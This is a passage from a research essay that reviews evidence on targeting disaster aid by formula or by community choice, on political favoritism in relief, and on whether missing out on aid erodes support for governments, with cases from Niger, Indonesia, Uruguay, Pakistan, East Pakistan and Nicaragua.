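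But a $3 grant is a weak test of whether leaders will take benefits for themselves. Alatas and colleagues defend the amount by citing a stampede in September 2008 that killed more than 20 people after a wealthy resident offered the same sum as charity. The stampede shows how badly poor people wanted the money, not that a village leader would risk looking greedy for it, and $480 would be a much greater temptation. The size of the grant could explain both the self-dealing in Niger and the suspicion of it.

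Past experience with formulas may also have mattered. Many Indonesians had recently seen a formula produce BLT's unpopular lists, whereas Niger's program had used a proxy means test in its first phase, and the study reports no comparable protests. Residents of a village where 85% of households are poor may also prefer to leave the choice to a formula, because anyone who draws up the list must turn down neighbors who are about as poor as the people chosen. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

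Large-scale emergency aid looks more like Niger's program than Indonesia's experiment, because the grants are worth fighting over and most people qualify. Local choice is therefore a riskier way to win acceptance than the Indonesian results alone suggest. But formulas may not always be popular either. Niger's villagers could see much of the process, because a survey team visited every household and the program had selected their villages by public lottery.

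### Favoritism in disaster relief

The committees in both experiments worked with outside facilitators and followed written procedures. Officials who hand out disaster relief often have more freedom, and several studies have measured how they use it. These studies matter for AI because a biased model may still be better than the people it replaces.

Bommer, Dreher and Perez-Alvarez (2019), in *Home Bias in Humanitarian Aid*, examined 6,228 sudden disasters, such as floods and earthquakes, in 50 countries between 1964 and 2017. The United States sent relief through its disaster assistance office after about 13% of them. That relief was 45% to 85% larger when the disaster hit the birth region of the country's leader, or roughly $850,000 to $1.5 million more for an average disaster. The estimates control for disaster type and local conditions such as population, night-time lighting and terrain.

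The leader's birthplace had no consistent effect on whether the United States sent aid. The bias in the amount sent was greater in countries with weak bureaucracies, and the researchers found no sign that American commercial or political interests explained it. This suggests that the recipient governments were directing the money, even though a foreign agency was paying.

The Philippine evidence concerns money that members of Congress can direct to repairs in their own districts. Atkinson, Hicken and Ravanilla, in *Pork & Typhoons*, used wind speeds to estimate how badly storms had hit each municipality, which gave them a measure of need that politicians couldn't influence. They then compared it with spending on projects such as school buildings in six years between 2001 and 2010. For a city the size of Tacloban, with about 221,000 people, they estimate these effects:

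| Difference between otherwise similar cities | Extra repair money |
|---|---|
| Mayor and member of Congress share a party | About $45,000 |
| Mayor and member of Congress share a clan | About $143,000 |
| Whole city exposed to the strongest winds in the data | About $1.27 million |

A clan tie was thus associated with about a ninth as much extra money as a direct hit from the worst typhoon. The clan estimate is shaky. When Atkinson and colleagues allow for differences between years, it only just reaches the loosest conventional threshold for significance, and the estimate for storms weakens even more. Apart from a few exceptional years, storm exposure did not predict the money well, so politics may not have been distorting a system that otherwise followed need.

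*Political connections and post-disaster assistance in rural Vietnam* (Trinh, Feeny and Posso, 2021) followed 276 rural communes that reported disasters in both 2012 and 2014. It compared each commune with itself over time and found that one more connection per household to a district official was associated with about a 31 percentage point higher chance of government support. This association held for family ties but not for friendships.

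The practical effect is smaller than 31 points, because no ordinary commune gains a whole connection per household. Communes that received support averaged only about 0.02 more connections per household than those that didn't. If the effect is proportional, that gap changes the chance of support by less than 1 percentage point. Trinh and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't firmly establish cause and effect, and they have no data on how much each commune received. Favoritism may be greater between households than between communes. Trinh and colleagues cite Caeyers and Dercon (2012), who studied 15 rural areas of Ethiopia and found that households with local political connections were more than 12 percentage points more likely to get cash or food after the 2002 drought.

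These estimates don't measure what the people passed over knew or thought, so they are evidence of uneven aid, not of lost legitimacy. They also show that people vary enormously in how well they allocate aid. In most years, Philippine repair money followed need so loosely that only a very bad formula would do worse. A formula would have much less room to improve on Niger's three committees, where self-dealing affected perhaps one grant in 45.

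### Where favoritism can survive a model

Using a model means officials no longer choose which households get the grant, but it may not change how money is divided between regions. Bommer and colleagues found bias in that regional division, so even a perfectly fair household formula would still be distributing an inflated sum in the leader's home region. Niger's program addressed part of this problem by selecting villages through public lotteries, with village authorities present.

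Someone also has to decide what the model should predict. Niger's two formulas used the same questionnaire but selected different kinds of households, because one predicted low consumption and the other food shortage. A minister who wanted to help a particular region could choose the definition of need that favored it, and every score would still be correct. Groups can lose out even when nobody intends it, as Indonesian widows did when the formula counted consumption and ignored earning power.

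The model can then score only the households it has data on, and for BLT, village heads partly determined which households those were. Both experiments avoided this problem by listing every household, but even a full registry has gaps. In Niger, about 6% of the households sampled from the registry could not be recognized when interviewers looked for them, because of errors such as a wrong village code. If families must apply for themselves, leaders can favor their friends by telling them first. Trinh and colleagues note that connections give people information about aid programs as well as influence over them.

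Training data can also introduce favoritism, depending on its source. Niger's proxy means test was estimated from a 2011 survey of household consumption. When Premand and Schnitzer re-estimated it with newer data from the villages themselves, its inclusion error fell by less than 1 percentage point, so the old data did little harm. A model trained on past aid decisions would be more worrying. One trained on Philippine repair spending, for example, would probably predict greater repair needs in towns whose mayors had relatives in Congress, and would keep favoring those towns after the politicians had left office.

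People can also change the answers that go into the model. In Niger, replacing the registry answers with those from a more careful survey cut the proxy means test's inclusion error by about 6 percentage points, as a share of recipients. The differences between the two sets of answers did not lean one way more for richer households than for poorer ones, which suggests carelessness or real changes more than organized cheating. But manipulation may take time to develop. Premand and Schnitzer cite Camacho and Conover's (2011) research on Colombia's poverty scores as evidence that it does, and they think the risk is greater once people understand a formula well. This is a problem for agencies, because families need to understand the formula to challenge a mistake.

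Finally, officials may be able to change the list after the model has produced it. Someone needs this power, because any formula will miss some families whose houses have just burned down. In Niger, a village meeting had it and made almost no changes. An official who can edit the list in private has more opportunity for favoritism than a committee member whose neighbors are watching, because anyone who sees the finished list will assume the formula chose every name.

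## Uruguay and Pakistan: how receiving or missing aid changes support for government

The experiments in Indonesia and Niger measured what people thought of a selection method, not the government behind it. Studies in Uruguay and Pakistan compared support for the government among households that narrowly qualified for aid and households that narrowly missed it. In Uruguay, support was 11 to 14 percentage points higher among recipients. In Pakistan, a clear gap appeared only among people whom interviewers had just made to feel poor. Neither study proves that missing out on aid turned people against their government, although the Pakistani one comes closer.

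### Comparing households near a cut-off

Simply comparing recipients with non-recipients is misleading because the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose an agency scores households from 0 (poorest) to 100 and pays everyone below 50. Before the program, 80% of households that score 30 support the government, as do 70% of those that score 50 and 60% of those that score 70. The payment then raises support among recipients by 10 percentage points. Support is now 90% among typical recipients, who score 30, and still 60% among typical non-recipients, who score 70. The gap is 30 points, but 20 of those points existed before the payment.

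Near the cut-off this problem almost disappears. A household that scores 49 is much like one that scores 51, and an interviewer's error could have swapped their scores. Support is 80.5% at 49 and 69.5% at 51, a gap of 11 points. One of those points still reflects the remaining difference between the households. Researchers remove it by fitting a line to the results on each side of the cut-off and measuring the gap between the lines at exactly 50. This method, called regression discontinuity, comes close to a randomized experiment, provided nobody can manipulate a score to cross the cut-off. Its main drawback is that it estimates the effect only for people near the cut-off, which leaves out the very poorest and the better-off people whose taxes pay for the program.

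### Uruguay's emergency payments

Uruguay's economic crisis of 2002 pushed unemployment to 17%, and discontent over it helped bring a left-wing coalition, Frente Amplio, to power in March 2005. The new government quickly launched a temporary emergency plan, PANES, which paid poor households about $70 a month until December 2007. The payment was more than half the average income that applicant households reported. Most recipients also got a food card. About 189,000 households applied and 102,000 qualified, or nearly a tenth of all Uruguayan households.

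*Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito 2009) estimates the political effect of PANES using the cut-off in its eligibility formula, a proxy means test. University researchers, including Vigorito, finished the formula only after interviewers had collected the data, so families and officials could not have tailored the answers to it. The government then followed the formula almost perfectly, and qualifying at the cut-off raised a household's chance of getting the money by 99 percentage points.

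About 18 months into the program, a survey reached 1,942 households close to the cut-off. The interviewers introduced themselves as university students and left questions about PANES until the end, so that recipients would not feel they had to praise the government to keep their money. They asked whether the current government was worse than, the same as or better than the previous one. About 84% of recipients said it was better, compared with 64% of non-recipients. The study's main estimate of 11 to 14 points is smaller than this gap because answers of "the same" are counted as half support. Manacorda and colleagues put the effect at 11 to 13 points in the version published in 2011.

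About 98% of non-recipients said that PANES had missed people who should have received it, and 92% said that it had paid people who should not have. Recipients were almost as critical, and about 77% agreed that the payments should have been smaller so that more people could benefit. Yet almost two-thirds of non-recipients still preferred this government to the last one. People can evidently think the selection was unfair and still support the government that made it. The economic recovery probably helped, since non-recipients' reported income per person grew by about 25% between 2005 and 2007.

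### Gratitude or resentment

The gap in Uruguay could come from recipients becoming grateful, non-recipients becoming resentful, or both. In the invented example, recipients end up at 80% and non-recipients at 70% because the payment raised recipients' support. But the same figures would result if everyone near the cut-off had started at 80% and exclusion had lowered non-recipients' support by 10 points. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a baseline, meaning the support the same households would have expressed without the program.

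Manacorda and colleagues built a rough baseline from Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey whose Uruguayan sample probably included few PANES applicants. They used it to predict confidence in the president from traits such as age, schooling and car ownership, then applied the predictions to their own sample. Non-recipients' actual confidence was close to the prediction and recipients' was far above it, which points to gratitude. But the predictions use only a few traits, and the two surveys took place about five months apart with different answer options. A national sample also can't show how people who had asked for help in a crisis would have felt if there had been no program to apply for.

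The study's own theory leaves more room for disappointment. It assumes that voters don't know how much a new government cares about people like them, so they infer it from what they receive. After one round of payments, a household's expectation of future aid is a weighted average:

expected aid = (*w* × initial guess + aid received) / (*w* + 1)

Here *w* is the weight that the household gives its initial guess, relative to a weight of 1 on what it actually receives. In the study's main calculation, *w* is 0.5 and the initial guess is about $45 a month. A household that receives $70 then expects about $62, and one that receives nothing expects about $15. The recipient's expectation rises by $17 and the non-recipient's falls by $30, so most of the gap between them comes from the non-recipient's lower expectation. This split depends on the initial guess, which the researchers assumed, so it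 is not a finding. If households had expected only $10, most of the change would be among recipients. But the model does describe how a family could lose faith in a government without bitterness, because it has learned not to expect much.

### Pakistan and the feeling of being poor

Pakistan launched the Benazir Income Support Program (BISP) in 2008, during a food, fuel and financial crisis. At first, members of parliament named the recipients. From 2011 the government scored families from 0 to 100 using a proxy means test and, with some exceptions, paid those who scored below 16.17. The payment was about $35 a quarter, roughly 6% of the average surveyed household's spending, so it mattered far less to a family's budget than the payment in Uruguay.

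*Does Relative Deprivation Condition the Effects of Social Protection Programs on Political Support?* (Kosec and Mo, 2022) combined this cut-off with an experiment on about 2,600 people in rural Pakistan. In spring 2013, interviewers asked respondents which of five monthly income brackets they fell into, and randomly varied the brackets. One set ran from under 2,000 rupees to over 10,000, and answers were spread across all five. The other ran from under 12,500 rupees to over 60,000, so 73% of people had to choose the lowest bracket, which implied that most others earned more. Respondents then answered seven questions, such as whether the courts guarantee a fair trial and whether they trusted the political system.

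| Average support at the cut-off (0 to 100) | Eligible for BISP | Not eligible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income brackets | 37.1 | 36.0 | 1.1 |
| Higher brackets, which made people feel poor | 38.8 | 30.0 | 8.8 |

Because of the exceptions, some families above the cut-off also received BISP, and crossing the line changed a household's chance of getting it by only 59 percentage points. Researchers estimate the effect of the aid itself by dividing the gap in support by 0.59. This gives about 15 points among people who saw the higher brackets and about 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, among the rest.

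The higher brackets lowered support by 6 points among ineligible people and raised it by less than 2 points among eligible people. Kosec and Mo attribute this difference to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They argue that people who feel poor start to think about whether the state is helping them, and that those left out see the missing aid as a loss. Their explanation resembles Gurr's account of relative deprivation.

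The randomized brackets let us compare non-recipients with other non-recipients, a baseline the Uruguayan study lacked. But this comparison isolates the effect of feeling poor, not of being left out. Feeling poor may make anyone think less of the state, and aid may protect recipients from that. If so, the people BISP excluded would have been just as unhappy with the state if the program had never existed. Only a comparison with villages that had no program could show whether this is true.

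The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between the two estimated effects, 15 points and 2, only just reaches the loosest conventional threshold for significance. Among people who saw the higher brackets, aid raised support by 24 points for those who had not felt poor beforehand, but had no measurable effect on those who had. Kosec and Mo take this as a sign that the brackets worked, since they could change the outlook only of people who did not already feel poor. But the result fits the theory badly, because if feeling poor makes people who miss out on aid less supportive of the government, those who had felt poor all along should also show a gap between recipients and non-recipients. There were only 545 people in that group, so the study may have been too small to detect one. If the pattern is real, the people most likely to turn against a government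 in a crisis may be those who have only just begun to feel poor.

### Fairness in imagined disasters

A cut-off study shows what happens when people do or don't get aid, but everyone in it lives under the same rules. To vary the fairness of the rules as well, Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, used a story about a flood. They gave one of 16 versions to each of 2,677 people, in student samples from the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia. The versions combined four features of the situation:

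- The government compensated every victim in proportion to their losses, or it left some out, including farmers who had lost their only source of income.
- Officials heard the victims before deciding, or refused their request for a meeting.
- The reader personally received help, or did not.
- The reader's family was short of food and other essentials, or had lost only a car it used at weekends.

Readers then rated seven statements from 1 to 7, including ones about whether the government had the right to make this kind of decision and whether they would be ready to protest against it. The average of these ratings measures legitimacy in the strict sense more closely than the Uruguayan question about which government was better.

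| Feature | Rating without it | Rating with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair distribution | 3.41 | 4.31 | +0.90 |
| Fair procedure | 3.55 | 4.17 | +0.62 |
| Help for the reader | 3.63 | 4.08 | +0.45 |
| Family in serious need | 3.97 | 3.74 | −0.23 |

Fair distribution affected legitimacy ratings twice as much as personal gain. If the two effects simply add up, people who were refused aid under a fair distribution would see the government as more legitimate than people who received aid under an unfair one. Serious need lowered the ratings only among readers who got no help.

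The ranking of the effects may partly depend on the story used. As Mazepus and van Leeuwen acknowledge, refusing a meeting that victims have asked for is probably more offensive than never offering one. Readers also had trouble separating the two kinds of fairness, since those who thought the procedure was fair tended to think the distribution was also fair. Other studies have found a different ranking. *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness and political support* cites a large set of experiments in which people's acceptance of a decision depended much more on whether it favored them than on whether the procedure was fair.

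The bigger difference from a real emergency is that the government in the story had enough money to help everyone, so leaving out the farmers was a choice. Most agencies have to leave somebody out. People may be more forgiving when they know the money has run out, but this experiment did not test that.

The experimenters had defined fairness as proportional compensation. Bechtel and Mannino (2022), in *Retrospection, fairness, and economic shocks*, instead asked 2,618 Americans to divide $10 million of relief between two imaginary counties, four times each. On average, a county with $24 million of damage received about $1.2 million more than one with $100,000 of damage. A county where the average household earned $10,000 received about $0.5 million more than one where it earned $100,000. Respondents therefore wanted more relief to go to counties with greater damage and need, but the increase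 was far from proportional, since $24 million is 240 times as much damage as $100,000.

A county's voting record had almost no overall effect on how much aid people gave it, although Republicans gave about $250,000 more to strongly Republican counties. People were more accepting of political favoritism when asked about it directly. Bechtel and Mannino report an average agreement of 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 10 with the statement that governments should prioritize the needs of those who voted for them.

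Bechtel and Mannino compared these choices with actual federal relief between 1993 and 2008. They found that relief had depended on damage and need much as respondents wanted, but had not matched their preferences about political ties. American voters would thus have some reason to object, as Filipinos would to the favoritism in their repair money. But the respondents were dividing other people's relief, and the experiment did not measure whether a bad division would reduce their trust in a government.

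### How long the changes last and whom they concern

In Uruguay, former recipients were still 8 to 12 points more supportive of the government than non-recipients three months after PANES ended, when their incomes were no longer higher. A successor program could not explain this, because it enrolled about 55% of both groups. Some former recipients still had their food cards, but the effect was about 8 points even among those without cards. Three months is a short time, however. Mazepus and van Leeuwen cite research that found fairly lasting effects of disaster relief on elections, and a study of floods in Croatia that did not.

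The Pakistani recipients had been getting BISP for about two to four and a half years, and by then the money alone had little detectable effect on their views. The 6-point drop among ineligible people is about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Interviewers recorded the drop in the same sitting as the question about income, so it could have been brief.

The effect in Uruguay was mostly on confidence in particular politicians. Former recipients' confidence was 19 points higher in the minister of social development, whose ministry ran PANES, and 9 points higher in the president. For parliament, local councils, political parties and the social security agency that paid out the money, the differences were only 2 to 3 points and could have been chance, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out larger ones. American voters seem to assign credit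 in a similar way. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* found that they reward the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness. A government that loses this kind of support may lose the next election without making the state less legitimate.

Pakistan provides better evidence about the state, because the questions concerned the political system. Among people who saw the higher brackets, aid had the clearest effect on views of the courts, political institutions and the protection of basic rights, at about 20 points each. To keep their interviewers safe, Kosec and Mo did not ask about political parties, so they could not separate views of the state from views of the ruling party. They argue that Pakistanis did not associate BISP with one party, noting that a rival party later put its own leader's picture on the program and that all three major parties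 promised to expand it in 2018. Both happened after the survey. In the spring of 2013, BISP still bore the name of the ruling party's assassinated leader, Benazir Bhutto, so some of the anger about the courts may have been anger at her party.

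## East Pakistan and Nicaragua: when disasters lead to unrest and when they do not

In Uruguay and Pakistan, researchers used survey scales to measure the political effect of missing out on aid. Historians and aid workers often go much further, claiming that bad disaster relief can bring down a government. They usually cite East Pakistan, which broke away to become Bangladesh a year after a cyclone in 1970, and Nicaragua, where a revolution overthrew the Somoza dictatorship in 1979, six and a half years after an earthquake. No formula decided who got help in either place. Relief failures probably hastened both collapses, but each regime already had determined opponents, and studies that compare many disasters disagree about whether disasters cause unrest.

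### The Bhola cyclone and the election of 1970

In 1970 Pakistan had two territories, one on each side of India, and a military government based in the west ruled both. On 12 November a cyclone struck the coast of East Pakistan, around the island of Bhola. It killed more than 350,000 people, according to the economists Mehmood and Mobarak (2025), and government help was slow to arrive. *'Cyclone Not Above Politics'*, a history based on newspapers and declassified documents, reports that after ten days aid workers had still seen no government response in some remote areas. After twelve days, newspapers printed photographs of relief goods piled up at the airport in Lahore, in the west. The government also refused the eastern governor's urgent request for more helicopters and turned down India's offer of 50 mobile hospitals.

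People in the East could follow much of this because the press criticized the relief effort despite martial law, as Dhaka Tribune's *Reliable Brokers* describes. On 7 December, less than four weeks after the storm, most of them voted in Pakistan's first general election. The Awami League, which wanted autonomy for the East, eventually won 160 of the 162 seats there, which gave it a majority in the national assembly. The military refused to hand over power. In March 1971 it began a violent crackdown, and by the end of the year, after a war, the East had become independent as Bangladesh.

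The League had plenty of support before the cyclone. Income per person was about a third lower in the East than in the West, although eastern exports, mainly jute, earned most of Pakistan's foreign currency. Bengalis had been fighting for recognition of their language since 1948. The League's leader, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman (Mujib), had proposed his autonomy program in 1966, and a mass movement in both East and West had driven out the previous military ruler in 1969.

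*'Cyclone Not Above Politics'* therefore treats the cyclone as speeding up a change already under way. No new leaders emerged from the disaster, and the existing ones kept their demands. Mujib said little about the relief effort until 26 November, when he used it to argue for the autonomy he had wanted all along. His answer on independence was "no, not yet". Maulana Bhashani, another prominent politician, called for independence at a rally in Dhaka on 23 November, but he had favored separation for years. On this reading, the cyclone probably enlarged the League's victory, but nobody can show that it decided the election.

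The League won 160 of the East's 162 seats, but its national majority was narrow. The West elected another 138 members, so a majority of the 300 required 151, and the League would have fallen short if ten of its seats had gone to other parties. The government had first scheduled the election for 5 October, five weeks before the cyclone, but postponed it because of floods. Had it kept that date, easterners would have voted before seeing how it handled the cyclone. The League might still have won its majority, since it was already expected to do well.

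The best quantitative evidence comes from *How Climate Shocks Produce Armed Rebellion* (Mehmood and Mobarak, 2026). The paper uses recovered images from an American weather satellite to estimate the cyclone's wind strength in each subdistrict. It then compares these estimates with election results from 1954 and 1970 and with the birthplaces of about 206,000 people whom Bangladesh officially recognizes as fighters in the war. Places that the storm hit harder gave more votes to the League and sent more people to fight. Both effects were larger where people already had grievances and where relief was weaker.

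Mehmood and Mobarak estimate that the cyclone led 48,613 people to join the guerrillas, about 24% of the fighters on the official list. That is a very large effect for one storm, but the estimate also implies that roughly three-quarters of the fighters would have joined without it.

The finding about relief is less secure than the finding about the storm, because politicians can choose where to send food but not where a storm hits. If the government sent less to areas it already regarded as hostile, those areas would have produced more rebels even with generous relief. Remote islands raise a similar problem, because boats had trouble reaching them and the state may never have had much of a presence there. The voting results are also harder to interpret because the areas with the worst damage voted only in January 1971, as Bitter Winter, a magazine on religious liberty, notes. By then everyone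 knew that the League had won a landslide elsewhere, and some people may have joined the winning side for that reason.

There is also reason to think 48,613 is too low. The method compares badly damaged places with places that escaped, so it misses any anger the whole province shared. A student in Dhaka who had lost nothing could still be furious about the photographs from Lahore.

People who lived through the events also disagreed about how much the cyclone mattered. Eric Griffel, who ran the American aid mission, called it "the real reason for the final break". The economist Rehman Sobhan, who helped design the autonomy program, has argued that the storm only dramatized an already inevitable outcome. Both give too little weight to what the military did after the vote. A government that holds an election and then rejects the result has lost legitimacy by Beetham's standard, however well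 it handled the relief. The crackdown then gave easterners a much stronger reason to take up arms than late food deliveries had.

People were also angry that a government in the West had neglected the East, and much less angry about which eastern villages got more than others. This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that protest is associated with a sense that one's group is deprived. Mujib and Bhashani had spent years telling easterners that they were a deprived group, and both had parties that could turn anger into votes.

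Pakistan's military government never had the chance to repair the damage in the East, but the newly independent Bangladesh learned from the disaster. *The 1970 Bhola cyclone, nationalist politics, and the subsistence crisis contract* (2017) argues that the cyclone put disaster management on the nationalists' agenda and that a famine in 1974 confirmed its importance. Bangladesh later built a network of warnings, shelters and volunteers that has greatly reduced deaths from major storms.

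### The Managua earthquake and the fall of Somoza

The Somoza family had ruled Nicaragua since 1936 with the help of the National Guard, a military force. On 23 December 1972 an earthquake destroyed the center of the capital, Managua, killing about 10,000 people and leaving 250,000 homeless. *De-centring Managua* (Lee, 2015) describes how the Guard initially disintegrated as its members left to help their families or joined in the looting. Once martial law and American troops had restored order, the Guard took control of relief supplies, and rumors spread that the regime was stealing them. The American embassy accepted that some aid had gone astray but blamed the chaos. The country's ruler, Anastasio Somoza Debayle, put himself in charge of reconstruction.

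Pérez writes in *Earthquakes Have Often Shaken Latin American Politics* that Somoza and the Guard diverted the aid to enrich themselves. However much they took, Managua's residents could see how little Somoza built. Rodgers reports in *A Symptom Called Managua* that the earthquake destroyed 75% of the city's housing and 90% of its commercial buildings, and that little was rebuilt despite the money from abroad.

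As in East Pakistan, much of the hostility predated the disaster. A failed attempt by conservatives to take power in 1967 had left hundreds dead. The Sandinistas, the left-wing guerrillas who eventually won, had been fighting since the 1960s. The Guard and the Somozas' lower-ranking followers had long preyed on shopkeepers, teachers and other people of modest means. But the regime's opponents were divided. The main conservative party had made a pact with Somoza in return for seats in a powerless legislature, and the regime's loudest critic, the newspaper editor Pedro Joaquín Chamorro, had not managed to build a coherent movement.

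The earthquake's main political effect seems to have been to unite business owners, labor unions and the Catholic Church. Pérez credits the earthquake with this alliance, and Lee agrees but attributes it partly to the rebuilding plan, as well as to stolen aid. Somoza had ordered people out of the old city center and surrounded it with barbed wire. American planners then helped design a new city that spread out around the ruins, with rich and poor in separate districts. Some of the planners hoped that this layout would also decentralize Somoza's power, but the plan strengthened him, and residents of every class disliked the result.

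If Lee is right, even an honest distribution of relief might not have saved the regime. A shopkeeper who received a fair share of the food could still object that Somoza had consulted nobody before closing the street where the shop had stood, a complaint as much about procedure as about who got what.

It is hard to say how much any of this contributed to Somoza's fall, because the regime survived for six and a half years after the earthquake and much else happened in that time, including the murder of Chamorro in January 1978, which set off strikes and riots. The evidence for Nicaragua is also historical narrative, without the kind of subdistrict data available for East Pakistan. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How disasters put leaders on trial*, the Nicaraguan analyst Roberto Fonseca said that Somoza's corruption was already there and that the earthquake "put it all in the light of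 day". The newspaper described the directness of the link between the earthquake and Somoza's fall as controversial.

The 1976 earthquake in Guatemala supports the idea that organization matters more than anger. According to *Disasters as Crisis Triggers for Critical Junctures?*, Guatemalan communities organized themselves after the disaster and built alliances across the country. The military-dominated state saw this cooperation as a fundamental crisis that required a response, and was apparently more alarmed by it than by the destruction.

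### Why studies of many disasters disagree

East Pakistan and Nicaragua are famous because their regimes fell. Historians write less about disasters that were not followed by revolution, so a list of well-known cases will make disasters look politically dangerous. Olson and Gawronski (2010), in *From Disaster Event to Political Crisis*, observe that most governments appear to come out of disasters weaker, but that some come out more popular and stronger. To find out what usually happens, researchers also need to count the disasters that did not lead to unrest.

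In 1998 the political scientists Cooper Drury and Richard Olson compared 12 countries from 1966 to 1980 and found more political unrest after more severe disasters. In 2007 Dawn Brancati studied earthquakes in 185 countries from 1975 to 2002 and found that they made conflict within a country more likely, especially when strong ones hit densely populated areas of poor countries that already had conflicts. A year later Philip Nel and Marjolein Righarts looked at many kinds of disaster in 187 countries and territories between 1950 and 2000. They also found a higher risk of violent conflict, mainly in poorer countries with considerable inequality, slow growth and governments that were neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. But Rune Slettebak found in 2012 that countries hit by storms, floods, droughts and other climate-related disasters had a lower risk of civil war.

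Brancati and Slettebak disagree partly because they studied different disasters. Brancati studied only earthquakes, which arrive without warning and can destroy a capital in a minute, while Slettebak excluded them. A drought does its damage over months, which gives people time to move away and governments time to act or to deny the problem.

The studies also measure different outcomes. A march on a government office counts as unrest in one study but is not counted in a study of civil war. Both kinds of result could therefore be correct. Survivors who have dug each other out of the rubble may be less inclined to join a rebel army, but may still march on the town hall a few weeks later over a missing payment.

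Statistical controls matter because large, poor and badly governed countries have more disasters and more wars. India has more floods and more insurgencies than Luxembourg partly because it is larger. A study that does not adequately control for size or poverty will find that disasters and conflict are correlated even if neither causes the other. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing each country with itself in other years, but major disasters in any one country are rare, so the estimates become less precise.

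Finally, some disaster data depend on political decisions. Many studies use EM-DAT, an international database that includes an event if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads the government to declare a state of emergency or ask for international help. Grossman (2024), in *No relief*, collected data on 546 disasters in lower-income countries between 1989 and 2019 and found that leaders declared an emergency in only 32% of them and asked for foreign aid in 27%. They were about 15 percentage points more likely to do either after a sudden disaster, such as a flood, than after a slow one, such as a drought. Grossman's explanation is that admitting to a drought makes a government look incompetent to donors, who would not blame it for an earthquake.

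A disaster as deadly as the Bhola cyclone would enter the database because of its death toll alone, so this bias mainly affects smaller and slower disasters. It could distort the results in either direction. A government that fears unrest might hide a drought, or it might declare an emergency to gain extra powers.

The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 shows that a disaster alone does not determine whether conflict worsens. It devastated Aceh, an Indonesian province where separatists had been fighting the government since 1976, and in August 2005 the two sides signed a peace agreement that has lasted. The tsunami also hit Sri Lanka during a separatist conflict, and several studies found that terrorism there escalated in the following years. In Aceh, the army had already weakened the rebels before the tsunami, a new Indonesian government wanted to negotiate, and the two sides had been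 in contact. The tsunami added urgency and brought in foreign donors who wanted peace. The different outcomes therefore do not show that relief was fairer in Aceh than in Sri Lanka.

### Storms, relief and autocracy

A disaster can also strengthen a government without causing unrest. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) explains this with a simple game. After a storm, a government decides whether to provide relief and whether to rule more harshly, and citizens then decide whether to rebel. Relief gives citizens less reason to rebel, and harsher rule makes a rebellion easier to put down. If the government anticipates how citizens will respond, its best option is to do both, and citizens do not rebel.

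In the Dominican Republic, for example, Rafael Trujillo had been president for less than a month in 1930 when a hurricane killed about 2,000 people. Even a critical biographer credited Trujillo with a prompt relief effort. But congress had suspended constitutional guarantees to let him deal with the emergency. Martial law lasted until 1934, and by then Trujillo had silenced the opposition or driven it underground.

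To test the idea more broadly, Rahman and colleagues used data from 1950 to 2020 on island countries between 500 and 1 million square kilometers in size. They chose islands because a storm can cross most of a small island, whereas in a large country it may hit one province without affecting national politics. They compared changes in democracy after storms with changes in island countries that had no storms, adjusting for each country's usual level of democracy and long-term trend.

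Democracy was measured on a standard scale from −10 to 10. In the year after a major storm, the score was about 0.7 points lower than it would otherwise have been, or 3.5% of the scale. An index based on wind, air pressure and the length of the storm's path over land gave a similar estimate of about 4%, which supports the result because governments cannot influence these physical measurements. Storms had no detectable effect on democracy in landlocked countries or in coastal countries with land borders.

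A fall of 0.7 points is small, but Rahman and colleagues add up the effects over the following six or seven years and get a fall of more than 5 points, which would bring a fairly democratic country close to borderline. That total deserves caution because island countries averaged about 4.7 both in the year after a storm and in other years, so the effect appears only after the statistical adjustments.

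The evidence for the bargain between governments and citizens is more indirect. Political rights worsened by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale after major storms, and coups did not become more common. Foreign disaster aid rose in years with storms. Countries that received more of it had weaker political rights, while those that received more ordinary development aid had stronger ones. But the worst storms attract the most disaster aid, so the aid may only reflect how bad the storm was. The figures also measure money sent to a country, which may differ greatly from what its households received. A government could also have tightened control because an emergency gave it the chance, without needing to buy anyone off.

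A quiet aftermath is poor evidence that relief was fair or that people regard the government as legitimate. In the game, citizens accept relief and keep quiet because rebellion would leave them worse off, whether or not they believe the government has any right to decide. The relief only has to satisfy the people who could cause trouble, so a government could prevent unrest and still neglect a small minority scattered across the country.

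### Studies that measure relief

Almost all of this research measures the severity of the disaster, such as an earthquake's magnitude or a storm's wind speed, but not the relief. It therefore cannot show whether aid went to the right people. If disasters do cause unrest, the reason could as easily be hunger, lost jobs, a weakened army or crowded camps as unfairly distributed aid.

Nepal comes closest to filling the gap. After two earthquakes struck the country in the spring of 2015, officials assessed the damage to each house to decide who would get cash. The Asia Foundation's *Aid and Recovery in Post-Earthquake Nepal* (2015) reports that they did this inconsistently, often in several rounds. The resulting lists of beneficiaries confused people, tensions rose, and protests in several places helped delay the grants. The village protests over Indonesia's cash payments followed a similar pattern.

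However, the protests did little to change local politics. People had noticed the errors and judged them unfair, but support for parties and their leaders did not change significantly. The fieldwork took place in June 2015, less than two months after the first earthquake, so it may have been too early for a loss of support to appear. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a protest about a list as a rejection of the government.

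*Natural disasters, aid distribution, and social conflict* (De Juan, Pierskalla and Schwarz, 2020) compares Nepalese villages using data on shaking intensity, violent events and aid distribution. Villages hit by the earthquake had fewer conflicts afterward, which supports the view that shared danger brings people together. But the more aid the government distributed, the weaker this calming effect was. The paper argues that irregular distribution can revive old divisions in places that were already unequal.

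That is plausible, but the amount of aid is only a rough measure of unfairness. A village that shared a large sum fairly would look the same in such data as one where the leader's relatives took most of it. More aid may also have gone to villages with worse damage or where local politicians were already competing for it. And a weaker calming effect does not mean that violence increased.

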